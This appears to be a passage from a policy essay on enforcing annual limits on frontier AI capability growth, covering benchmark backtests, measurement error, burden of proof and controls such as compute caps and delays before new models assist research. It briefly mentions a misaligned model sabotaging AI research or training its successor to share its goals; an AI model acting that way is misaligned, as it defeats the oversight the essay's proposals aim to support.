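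His argument applies to a growth limit in simplified form. Let x be the pressure on an authority to allow more growth, and suppose the authority gives way in proportion. Under a yearly rule, growth exceeds the limit by x. Under a path rule, the level exceeds the path by x, so this year's growth exceeds the limit only by the change in x since last year. If the correlation between one year's pressure and the next is ρ, the variance of that change is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of x. With ρ = 0.8, the variance of growth is 40% of what it would be under the yearly rule. The path rule produces less variance whenever ρ is above 0.5, and pressure from commercial and military rivals probably persists from year to year.

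A path also removes much of the reward for cheating. If someone pushes the frontier 6 points over the limit, a path rule deducts those points from the next year's allowance, while a yearly rule leaves them permanently in the base for later limits.

But capability, unlike prices, does not fall. If year one had ended at 185, the path would require a drop of 5 points in year two. In practice, the authority would have to forbid all progress for eighteen months, just after failing to enforce a much milder rule. It would be strongly tempted to draw a new path instead.

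The Federal Reserve's experience supports this worry. In August 2020 it announced that it would aim for inflation that averaged 2% over time, so after a period of low inflation it would let inflation run somewhat above 2%. It named no averaging period and did not promise to make up for inflation that was too high. Inflation reached about 7% in 2022 on the Fed's preferred index, and by the end of 2024 prices stood roughly 9% above a 2% path drawn from 2020. Closing that gap would have taken about nine years of 1% inflation. The Fed never attempted it, and in August 2025 it dropped the make-up strategy.

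The Fed had promised to correct growth that was too slow and forgive growth that was too fast. An AI authority needs to do the opposite, because the danger comes from exceeding the limit. Recovering half of any excess each year, as in the last row of the table, would keep some of the deterrent effect, and the authority would have a better chance of enforcing it.

Measurement favours the yearly rule, partly because ErnestScribbler finds that time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Pretraining loss has a similar problem, since oaoage reports Kaplan as saying that companies' curves can be compared only by slope. A path also has to remain usable whenever benchmarks change or old scores are revised. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one edition of the ECI and slightly behind in a later one. A path rule therefore needs a procedure for redrawing the whole path on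 the new scale without changing how much growth it allows.

### Saved allowances and uneven progress

Suppose year one ends at 164, so companies have used only 4 of their 10 points. The path rule still allows 180 at the end of year two, so they may gain 16 points that year. The yearly rule allows 174, because the 6 unused points expire.

If unused points expire at the end of the year, companies have a reason to use them all by December, as government departments do with their budgets. Letting companies save points without limit would legally entitle them to a very large jump after a few years of slow growth, which is the overhang problem. A sensible compromise is to let 2 or 3 unused points at the frontier carry over for one year only.

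Progress comes in jumps. On Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini raised the frontier by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 raised it by 6.0 more in December. Since GPT-5 in August 2025, companies have released better models more often, and no release up to mid-August 2026 added more than 3.2 points. A 10-point limit can allow one jump as large as those in 2024, but not two in the same year.

Some jumps also bring forward progress that would have come anyway. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd thought that one likely reason was an unusually large training run, since the model cost about five times as much to use, and that Anthropic could not keep increasing its training compute at that rate. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly attributes the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to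 scale up pretraining, then applying the research accumulated in that time and using computing power that was already available.

Averaging growth over two years would smooth out such jumps, but the authority would take longer to detect a real acceleration. Even a one-off jump may add real danger, because defenders face the new model on the day it arrives, whatever the average.

### Which twelve months, and which date?

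A calendar-year limit of 10 points allows a company to gain 10 points in December and 10 more in January. A rolling window, which compares each day with the same day a year earlier, prevents this. But the measured growth can drop overnight when an old release enters the year-earlier baseline. By Epoch's scores, the frontier had risen 20 points in the twelve months to 11 September 2025. The next day the figure was 13.4, because the frontier hadn't changed but the baseline now included o1-mini. Companies could predict these dates and schedule releases for them.

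Using calendar years makes it easier to publish a ceiling in advance so that everyone can plan around it. Adding a smaller limit of perhaps 5 points over any three months would deal with the December problem.

The law must also say when a model counts. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, OpenAI already had an unreleased model with a pretraining loss of 0.732 in November. That is 0.028 lower than the loss of the model Pachocki credits with the breakthroughs in math. If models count only from release, this progress does not count until OpenAI releases the model. The choice of date also affects how fast progress appears to be. The six months of progress Todd describes took two months by one date, or three with an extra month allowed for Mythos to reach full release.

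Starting the clock when training begins would give the authority the most warning, but the authority would have to predict the finished model's score. Starting it at first internal use seems best, because evaluators can test the model by then, and this is also when the model can begin to speed up research on its successor.

### Testing a limit on the record from 2022 to 2026

A back-test applies a rule to past data to see when the rule would have taken effect. Suppose the law had limited growth in each calendar year to one and a half times the earlier rate, and companies had released the same models they did.

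| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Limit per year | First breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 6 points | 9 points | 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) |
| Time horizon, if growth sped up by 40% | 1.7 doublings | 2.6 doublings | None |
| Time horizon, if it doubles every 3.5 to 4 months | 1.7 doublings | 2.6 doublings | Autumn 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, on METR's fitted lines | fall of 0.022 | fall of 0.033 | End of April 2026 |

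On the ECI, the frontier began 2024 at 126.2, so a limit of 9 points a year would have put the ceiling at 135.2. The model o1-mini scored 136.6, and o1 was clearly over the ceiling in December, at 142.7. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, would have broken the limit again. By mid-August 2026, the frontier had risen 7.4 of the 9 points allowed for that year.

The date depends somewhat on the base period, because the rate of 6 points comes partly from models that did not exist at the start of 2024. A legislature then might have looked at the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about 7 points in a year, and set the limit at nearly 11. o1-mini would have barely complied, and o1 would have broken the limit three months later.

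A 9-point path starting from the same level would have been much stricter. Its ceiling for the end of 2027 is 162.2, which Claude Fable 5 passed in June 2026. If the authority had started enforcing the path at that point, it would have had to stop all progress until 2028.

It is unclear from time horizons whether growth would have stayed within a limit of one and a half times its earlier rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months until 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that their growth had sped up by 40% in October 2024, which the limit would have permitted. But METR's later estimates put the doubling time at under four months. If that pace began in October 2024, frontier models would have reached the limit for 2025 by the autumn. For 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the limit would have been about 29 hours. METR considers its measurements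 unreliable beyond 16 hours, so nobody could have established that a model had exceeded the limit.

Pretraining loss would have signalled a breach more than a year and a half later than the ECI, and the date is also uncertain. The straight lines that Cotra, Denain and their colleague fitted put the breach at the end of April 2026. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had in early 2025. Judged by the best loss achieved so far, OpenAI had made no progress in 2026 by then, and the breach came with a later model, at the latest GPT-6.2 in November. A limit based on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have allowed loss to fall by about 0.12 a year, and even the fitted lines would not have crossed it until mid-November. Letting OpenAI save its unused allowance from 2023 onwards would have delayed the breach on the fitted lines by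 less, from April to July.

### What to make of the disagreement

Loss gave no signal in 2024 because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The opposite happened in 2026 and is harder to explain. Loss fell sharply while the public ECI stayed close to its trend. On 13 August the best score was 162.5, 2 points below Epoch's trend line and within its margin of error. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why the loss curve bent and the capability indexes did not.

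Companies also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. Epoch's score for Anthropic's best public model rose 12.5 points in the six and a half months to June 2026, or about 23 points a year. Much of that gain was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, so the frontier rose more slowly. A limit on the frontier alone would miss a company accelerating from behind until it took the lead.

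Naam adds a reason to doubt all these alarms: between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete inside the company grew far more slowly than benchmark extrapolations implied.

An authority that could choose among measures after the fact could have justified either acting or not acting in almost any month since September 2024, which strengthens the case for a single binding measure. A sharp change in any other measure could trigger an early review of next year's allowance without changing this year's.

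The back-test also raises doubts about a constant limit. It would have stopped o1-mini, a model that nobody now considers dangerous, but allowed most of the progress of 2026, when AI began to speed up its own development. The limit would make more sense if it took effect only above a stated level of capability, or if the yearly allowance shrank on a published schedule as the frontier approached such a level.

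## Judging from uncertain data whether the limit was broken

If the law caps growth at 10 points a year and the best measured score rises by 12, the true gain could easily be 9 or 15. The authority has to act before anyone can tell which. Central banks also act on figures that later turn out to be wrong, and economists have studied how much these errors matter.

### Judging the Federal Reserve on later data

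The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, is a simple formula for a central bank's interest rate:

rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its sustainable level. Taylor showed that the rule closely matched the interest rates the Federal Reserve had set since 1987, but he used revised data that the Fed didn't have at the time. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the rule's rates for 1987–1992 from the forecasts that Fed staff wrote in each quarter. These rates differed from those based on revised data by up to nearly 2 percentage points. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.58 points, slightly more than that of the Fed's own quarterly rate changes.

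On the revised data, the Fed kept its rate below the rule in 1992, and some observers thought it had responded sensibly to financial trouble. But the recovery looked much weaker in the data available at the time, which put the Fed's rate above the rule. Anyone enforcing the rule would have found the Fed too lax using the revised data and too strict using the original data.

The output gap is especially hard to estimate. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, calculated it for the US from 1966 to 1997 using eight methods. They applied each method first to the data available in each quarter and then to the data available in early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With five of the methods, the early estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so it showed an overheated economy when the later one showed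 a weak economy, or the reverse. Corrections to the output figures caused only a small part of the revisions, which came mainly from the difficulty of estimating the current trend without knowing what would happen next.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the problem had eased. *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Edge and Rudd, 2012) found that the Fed's estimates were more reliable after the mid-1990s, with the typical revision falling from 1.13 to 0.53 times the normal variation in the gap. But *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Quast and Wolters, 2023) points out that this comparison treats the Fed's estimates made in October 2008 as final. Measured against the estimates made in December 2016, the 0.53 figure rises to 0.92. Economists had revised their models after the financial crisis, and such revisions can change estimates for up to two decades earlier.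 Quast and Wolters agree that the Fed no longer tends to underestimate the gap, but how much its estimates have improved depends on which later version is treated as correct.

Capping annual growth at a fixed number of points avoids part of this problem, because the authority only has to compare two scores. Under a law against growth "faster than trend", it would also have to estimate the trend.

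### A price index that rose too fast

In 1995 the US Senate appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to check the consumer price index (CPI). They concluded in the *Final Report of the Advisory Commission to Study the Consumer Price Index* (Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues, 1996) that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The commission had no research budget, so it combined existing studies. It divided consumer spending into 27 categories and estimated how far the index failed to allow for better products in each. Where no research existed, it sometimes extrapolated from similar goods, such as from computers and televisions to electronic toys.

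New and improved products accounted for 0.6 points of the total. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the index a decade or more after they had become common, when their prices had already fallen by 80% or more. Another 0.4 points came from ignoring how people switch to whatever has become relatively cheap, and 0.1 came from the spread of discount stores.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, objected that the commission extrapolated too freely and neglected products that had got worse. According to The New York Review of Books, some economists believed that the bureau already allowed too much for quality. Gordon, a former member of the commission, reviewed the estimate in *The Boskin Commission Report* (2006). He cut the part for new and improved products from 0.6 to 0.4 points, but found that the commission had badly underestimated how much people switch between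 types of goods. His new total was 1.2 to 1.3 points, so the original total was nearly right, although two of its main parts were wrong. After two decades of improvements to the index, *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (Moulton, 2018) put the remaining bias at about 0.85 points.

An authority that lowers its limit to allow for a known bias in an AI index should estimate that bias again every year, because it can change. Gordon calculates that if the CPI had overstated inflation by 1.5 points a year since 1569, a typical person then could have afforded 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. Pieter Brueghel, who died that year, painted people who were plainly better fed, so the bias can't have been that large for the whole period.

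### What can go wrong when measuring AI growth

Sampling noise comes from the particular questions in a test and from luck in answering them. Epoch AI publishes a range with most scores on its capability index. The range for OpenAI's o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7, which is as wide as a year's allowance. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no range because they define the scale, but their test results were noisy too. More questions and more attempts reduce this noise.

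Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability. A model may do much better with different instructions, better software tools or more computing time. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that researchers poorly understood how much such enhancements improve performance. When the FrontierMath benchmark came out, the best models scored below 2%, and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. But OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, had access to the benchmark and used far more computing power per question, so some of the rise may reflect the test conditions.

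Imperfect elicitation distorts measured growth only if it gets better or worse over the year. If evaluators miss 4 points of ability in both the old model and the new one, measured growth is still correct. But if they miss 2 points in the old model and 6 in the new one, a true gain of 12 points looks like 8.

The limit also has to specify whether gains from better tools count as growth. Suppose last year's best model scored 150 with last year's tools and scores 153 with this year's, while the new model scores 161 with this year's tools. Growth is 11 points if the limit counts improved tools and 8 if it doesn't. A limit meant to reduce danger should count them, since attackers will use the new tools too. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for AI agents with basic and with optimised tools and prompts, and an authority could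 likewise report both kinds of score.

Re-estimation can change old scores even when nobody retests the models. GPT-5 nano has 139.8 points in one edition of the index and 138.8 in another. The newest scores are the most likely to change this way because few models have been tested on the hardest benchmarks. As with the output gap, estimates are least certain for the period the authority has to judge.

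Some models are missing from the data altogether. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models on the charts that Kaplan published in December. They date from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If unreleased models were 3 points ahead of public ones at the start of the year and 8 points ahead at the end, public scores would understate growth by 5 points.

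### How much a gain of 12 points proves

Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the true score and the error is normally distributed, the range is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 6.84/3.29, or about 2.1 points. Growth is the difference between two scores. If both scores have this standard error and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.9 points.

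If the limit is 10 points and true growth was exactly 10, noise alone would produce a measured gain of 12 or more about one time in four. To keep the risk of a wrong accusation to one in twenty, the authority would need a measured gain of at least

10 + 1.645 × 2.94 = 14.8

These figures cover only sampling noise. If the published range has a 95% chance of containing the true score, the threshold falls to 14.1. It also falls if the two models took the same tests, because some of their errors cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is 13.4. An authority should therefore have its statisticians estimate the uncertainty of the difference directly.

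The real figures for 2025 are close to this example. The best score rose 11.7 points, from 142.3 (o1) to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro). Under a 10-point limit, and given the published ranges for both models, a gain of 13.9 points would have been needed to prove a breach to the 95% standard. The authority would have thought a breach about 75% likely but could not have proved it.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores adds a further bias, because the top-scoring model has usually been lucky. At the end of 2025, the top three models were within 2 points of one another, while a year earlier o1 had been far ahead of its rivals. If the three were equally capable, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 points too high, enough to explain the whole excess over 10. Testing the leading model again on new questions and using only the second result would correct this.

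### Who has to prove what?

The answer is reversed if companies have to prove that they stayed within the limit. For 95% confidence that true growth was no more than 10, the measured gain must be no higher than

10 − 1.645 × 2.94 = 5.2

Measured gains of 12 and 8 would then both count as breaches. This table shows how likely the authority is to find a breach under three standards, again allowing only for sampling noise.

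| True gain | Authority must prove a breach (above 14.8) | Neither side has the burden (above 10) | Company must prove compliance (above 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 8 | 1% | 25% | 83% |
| 12 | 17% | 75% | 99% |
| 16 | 65% | 98% | over 99% |

Companies would plan around these odds. If the authority must prove a breach, a company can aim for a true gain of 10 points and have a 95% chance of avoiding a penalty, but if the company must prove compliance, it can aim for no more than 0.3 points to have the same chance. A 10-point limit would nearly halt growth under the second rule, so the legislature has to choose the limit and the burden of proof together.

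### Weighing false alarms against misses

Wrongly finding a breach punishes a company that complied, delays useful products and makes other companies doubt that restraint will protect them. Missing a real one lets a more capable system arrive before defenders are ready and, under a yearly rule, also raises the starting point for the next year's limit.

If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, the authority should act when the probability of a breach is above F/(F + M). The next table gives the measured growth that corresponds to this threshold, assuming the authority has no other evidence about how fast capability grew.

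| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability of a breach needed to act | Measured gain needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 as much | 95% | 14.8 |
| 1/3 as much | 75% | 12.0 |
| The same | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 8.0 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 5.2 |

Demanding 95% certainty before doing anything therefore implies that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for a ruinous fine, but hardly for an order to run more tests, which is a small burden on a compliant company. The standard of proof should depend on the severity of the response. An authority might order tests at a measured gain of 8, reduce next year's allowance at 12 and impose heavy penalties only near 15. When a company is close to a capability that could cause a catastrophe, a miss would do far more harm, so the company should have to prove that it is within the limit.

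Other evidence can move these thresholds. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding is too uncertain to justify a fine, but it would be a good reason to order tests at a lower measured gain.

### Can a warning band or a vote settle doubtful cases?

A warning band is a range of results that leads to closer scrutiny but no penalty. With the errors calculated above, it would run from 5.2 to 14.8, almost as wide as the annual allowance. Narrowing it to 8 to 12 would take about six times as much independent evidence, and Epoch's index already uses 41 benchmarks.

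Measuring over a longer period is a cheaper way to reduce the error relative to the limit. The error in a two-year gain is no larger than in a one-year gain, because both compare only two scores. With a two-year limit of 20 points, the authority could prove a breach at 24.8 points, which is 24% over the limit, compared with 48% for a one-year limit of 10 points. Two-year results would come too late to prevent much harm, so the authority could use one-year results to order tests and two-year results to impose fines.

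Another possibility is to declare a breach only if at least two of three measures show one. If each measure gave a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would do so together only 2.8% of the time. But AI measures often disagree because they cover different things. In the back-test of a limit set at one and a half times earlier growth, the capability index alone showed a breach in September 2024. Under a two-of-three rule using the index, time horizons and pretraining loss, the breach would have been declared in autumn 2025 at the earliest, and possibly not until April 2026.

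Adding data can also add errors. Orphanides and van Norden found that methods that used inflation as well as output estimated the output gap no better than methods that used output alone, because the more complicated models had more quantities to estimate. It would be simpler to have two or three teams of evaluators apply the same measure independently, then investigate any large disagreement. This would reveal careless testing and differences in elicitation, but not a flaw in the measure itself.

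### Freezing the index for legal purposes

The US government never revises the basic CPI after publishing it, because contracts and pensions depend on it. Boskin and colleagues therefore recommended two indexes: a monthly one that would never be revised, and an annual one whose history statisticians would keep revising as they learned more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later added a supplementary index that allows for people switching between types of goods. Between 2000 and 2006, it rose 0.38 percentage points a year more slowly than the basic CPI. Gordon could tell from this gap that Boskin and colleagues had underestimated the bias from ignoring such switching.

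A growth limit could use the same arrangement. Each January, the authority would fix the difficulty and slope of every benchmark in the legal index, so that a new model's score depended only on its own results. Researchers would maintain a second index and revise it freely. If the second index showed faster growth than the legal one, the authority could adjust the next year's limit.

When the legal index changes each January, the authority should publish the old and new versions side by side. The law also needs a date for finalizing the past year's verdict, perhaps the end of March, to leave time for repeat tests. Waiting for a definitive measurement would be futile. In 2012, for example, the Fed was still substantially revising its estimates for 2001.

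Suppose a company finishes the year with a measured gain of 9.6 points, and a new edition of the index later puts it at 10.7. The authority should not penalize the company, which could only plan around the index in force at the time. If later revisions could lead to penalties, the company would have to stay far below the limit and would have a strong reason to fight improvements to the index. The authority could still allow less growth the following year, since the extra capability exists whether or not anyone was at fault. This protection should not apply if the score changed because the company had withheld a model or test results.

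## Choosing the controls that keep growth under the limit

Evaluators can score a model only after a company has trained it, which is too late to prevent excess growth. To keep growth under a limit, an authority has to restrict something earlier, such as the chips, AI assistants or training runs used to build the next model. Nobody has yet tried any of these controls at full strength, so estimates of their effects come from modelling.

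### Reserving chips for customers and safety work

A company can use its chips for inference (running finished models) or for research and training. The AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies use at least 70% of their computing power on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group is confident that severe limits make sense once AI can replace human software engineers, but its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

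The obvious way to cheat is to do capability research and call it safety research. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety work and most of the code, so that any capability gains also went to competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of these experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would begin with a minimum of about 5% for safety research and raise it once the publication rules worked. Companies could also evade the limit through their customers, because an outside firm could use a model to generate training data and sell it back. Companies would have to stop buying such data and stop training on their customers' conversations.

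Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research slows growth only if that compute comes out of capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. In the model, if the company takes the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. This can be worth doing anyway, because in Gan's main scenario it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, although these figures rest on assumed risks.

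### A cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean would directly restrict capability research, which they define as any work that improves capability, including work by AI agents that help with it. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. Most of the rest is idle or used to check for misuse.

The weak point in restricting capability research is the definition of what counts. Westover and Sheffield observe in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but would leave no compute for safety. They offer a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project matters less than missing one that advances capabilities.

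How much a cap slows research depends on how much research needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to 23% of its previous level. If labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.23^0.45, or 52%, of its earlier pace. But AI agents that do research also run on the restricted chips, so if they did all the work and their labour fell in proportion, progress would fall to 23%. A cap should therefore become more effective as AI takes over more of the research.

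Larsen and Dean's estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year is rough, but Gan's model gives a similar figure. The model assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, and that the total stock of chips doubles every six months. With a 15% share of compute, research at any given date and level of capability is √(15/64), or 48%, as fast as with a 64% share. A takeoff that would last 18 months at 64% lasts 27 months at 15%, a delay of nine months. The slower pace alone would stretch it to 37 months, but the company keeps adding chips.

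The delay is therefore nine months. Even if the takeoff were much longer and the constant share stayed in force throughout, the delay would not exceed about 12.6 months, which is how long 15% of a growing stock takes to equal 64% of the original stock.

All these estimates assume that research needs a lot of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without additional hardware. The strongest objection to that scenario is that experiments need chips. If the objection is wrong, a cap on compute would be least effective against this kind of runaway growth, which is also when the world would most need a cap to work.

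### Keeping the newest models out of research

Another control limits which AI models can assist AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier. Companies could still sell newer models, so the public could use each one before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The rule would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

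A rule on the age of models used in AI research gets stricter automatically when progress speeds up. At 10 points a year, a nine-month-old model is 7.5 points behind the newest one, and at 30 points a year it is 22.5 behind. The AI Futures Project finds that a constant cap on compute produces most of its delay while capability is still fairly low. The age rule slows the later stages more, when the danger is greater and smarter AI could help with safety. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal or slightly better overall because they take effect immediately, but would ideally use both. Under the age rule, auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as assisting AI research, and any exemption for safety work would invite abuse.

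Amodei favours a much shorter wait. His second essay proposes a law barring a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure.

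Lifland modelled both waits on the generous assumption that they began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The second column of the table uses dprkay's estimate that Anthropic's in-house models gain 29 points a year.

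| Wait | How far behind the permitted model is | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 points | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | 4.8 points | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The effects are small because research continues with the previous model, which is nearly as good. After 14 days it is only about a point behind, which is less than the gap dprkay noticed between what seemed to be two versions of one model.

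The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain 84 days in total. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt even the longer wait unilaterally.

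If anything, his arithmetic overstates the policy's benefit, since Gould and Bostock get 37 days once they allow for research with older models. By the same arithmetic, a 60-day wait would gain almost a year, but the model gives four months. Both gains fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to get from pacing. Lifland notes that the experiment has some value as practice, because Anthropic will learn how to keep a model out of its own research.

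Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic loses time against its rivals while its researchers keep working, so the postponed model can start with better methods.

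### Permission to train

An authority could also approve each training run in advance. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model, and wants the government to be able to block training as well as release. Lifland supports that power but expects the judgments to be disputed. He prefers compute caps for slowing development.

To enforce a growth limit this way, the authority would have to predict the score of a model that didn't exist yet. Suppose the ceiling is 170 and the authority forecasts a score of 168, with a standard error of 3 points. The finished model would have a one-in-four chance of exceeding the ceiling. The authority could instead grant permission only until the next test. The company would test partly trained versions and stop when one reached 170. That would be safer, but companies now improve the same model repeatedly through reinforcement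 learning, so the law would have to specify when one run ends and another begins.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would test for danger instead of capability. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. Companies would then gain by choosing safer methods, even expensive ones. However, like any safety gate, this system could not enforce an annual growth limit. Assessors would also have to estimate a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

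### Which surprises does each control absorb?

Central banks once argued over whether to fix the interest rate or the quantity of money. William Poole's *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970) showed that the better choice depends on where the surprises come from. Fixing the quantity of money works better when people suddenly spend more, because interest rates then rise and dampen the boom, which a fixed rate would let continue. When people merely want to hold more cash, a fixed quantity of money would push up interest rates and cause an unnecessary slump, so the bank does better to fix the rate and supply the cash. A bank that knows how large each kind of surprise tends to be can usually do better still by mixing the two.

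The same reasoning applies to AI compute caps. A cap on the share of a company's chips that may do capability research is easy to confuse with a cap on the number of chips that may do it, but the two are different.

| Surprise | Fixed share of chips | Fixed quantity of chips | Nine-month rule for AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies install more chips than expected | Growth rises | No effect | Growth rises |
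| People discover a better algorithm | Growth rises | Growth rises | Growth rises |
| AI becomes much better at research | Growth rises at once | Growth rises at once | Growth rises nine months later |

A cap set as a fixed quantity is better than one set as a fixed share while companies are building data centres quickly. The nine-month rule deals with a surprise that neither cap can handle, which supports the mixture that elifland and romeo prefer. None of the three controls prevents growth from rising after a human discovery, so the authority would still need to adjust them. All three depend on auditors who can see what a company's chips are doing, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026).

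### Adjusting the cap by formula

The Taylor rule for interest rates is an obvious model for such adjustments. A similar rule for AI might be

new share = old share − 2 × (measured growth − limit)

Suppose capability research uses 64% of compute, and growth is 16 points against a limit of 10. The excess is 6 points, so the share falls by twice that, 12 percentage points, to 52%. Companies could predict the change from published figures, and the authority would have little discretion to favour any of them.

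Cutting capability research's share of compute from 64% to 52% may not be enough. That is a cut of about a fifth, but if the total stock of chips quadruples during the year, as in Gan's scenario, capability research ends up with 3.25 times as many chips as before. Under the Taylor rule, a central bank avoids a similar mistake by raising its interest rate by more than inflation has risen. A smaller rise would make borrowing cheaper after allowing for inflation, so the bank would be loosening its policy while appearing to tighten it.

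*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models progress as dependent on how fast research compute grows. Suppose each doubling of research compute adds 8 index points, so two doublings a year produce the growth of 16 points.

| Year | Share under the formula | Resulting growth | Share needed to hold growth at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 16.0 | |
| 1 | 52% | 13.6 | 38% |
| 2 | 45% | 14.3 | 23% |
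| 3 | 36% | 13.6 | 13% |

Growth stays well above the limit even though the authority cuts the share every year. To hold growth at 10, research compute can double only 1.25 times a year, or grow about 2.4-fold, so the share has to fall by about 40% a year while chips keep accumulating. If growth did reach 10, the formula would stop lowering the share, and growth would rise again. The authority would do better to set an allowance in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality, and let it grow about 2.4-fold a year. It could then use measured growth to make smaller corrections.

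Faster algorithmic progress can push growth over the limit even when the allowance is well chosen. If AI assistants become so useful that each doubling of research compute adds 10 points instead of 8, growth in year one is 17 points, an increase even though the authority cut the share. The model leaves out this danger because it assumes that better algorithms come only from compute for experiments.

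Delays cause a different error. Suppose a 52% share really would bring growth down to 10 points, but models finished in the first year depend mostly on earlier research. The authority would again measure growth of 16 points and cut the share to 40%. Once both cuts took effect, growth would fall to about 4 points, and companies would have good reason to complain. Central banks avoid some of these errors by responding to inflation forecasts as well as past figures. An AI authority could similarly forecast growth using pretraining loss and the fortnightly reports on compute use that Larsen and Dean suggest.

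### How far to cut when the effect is uncertain

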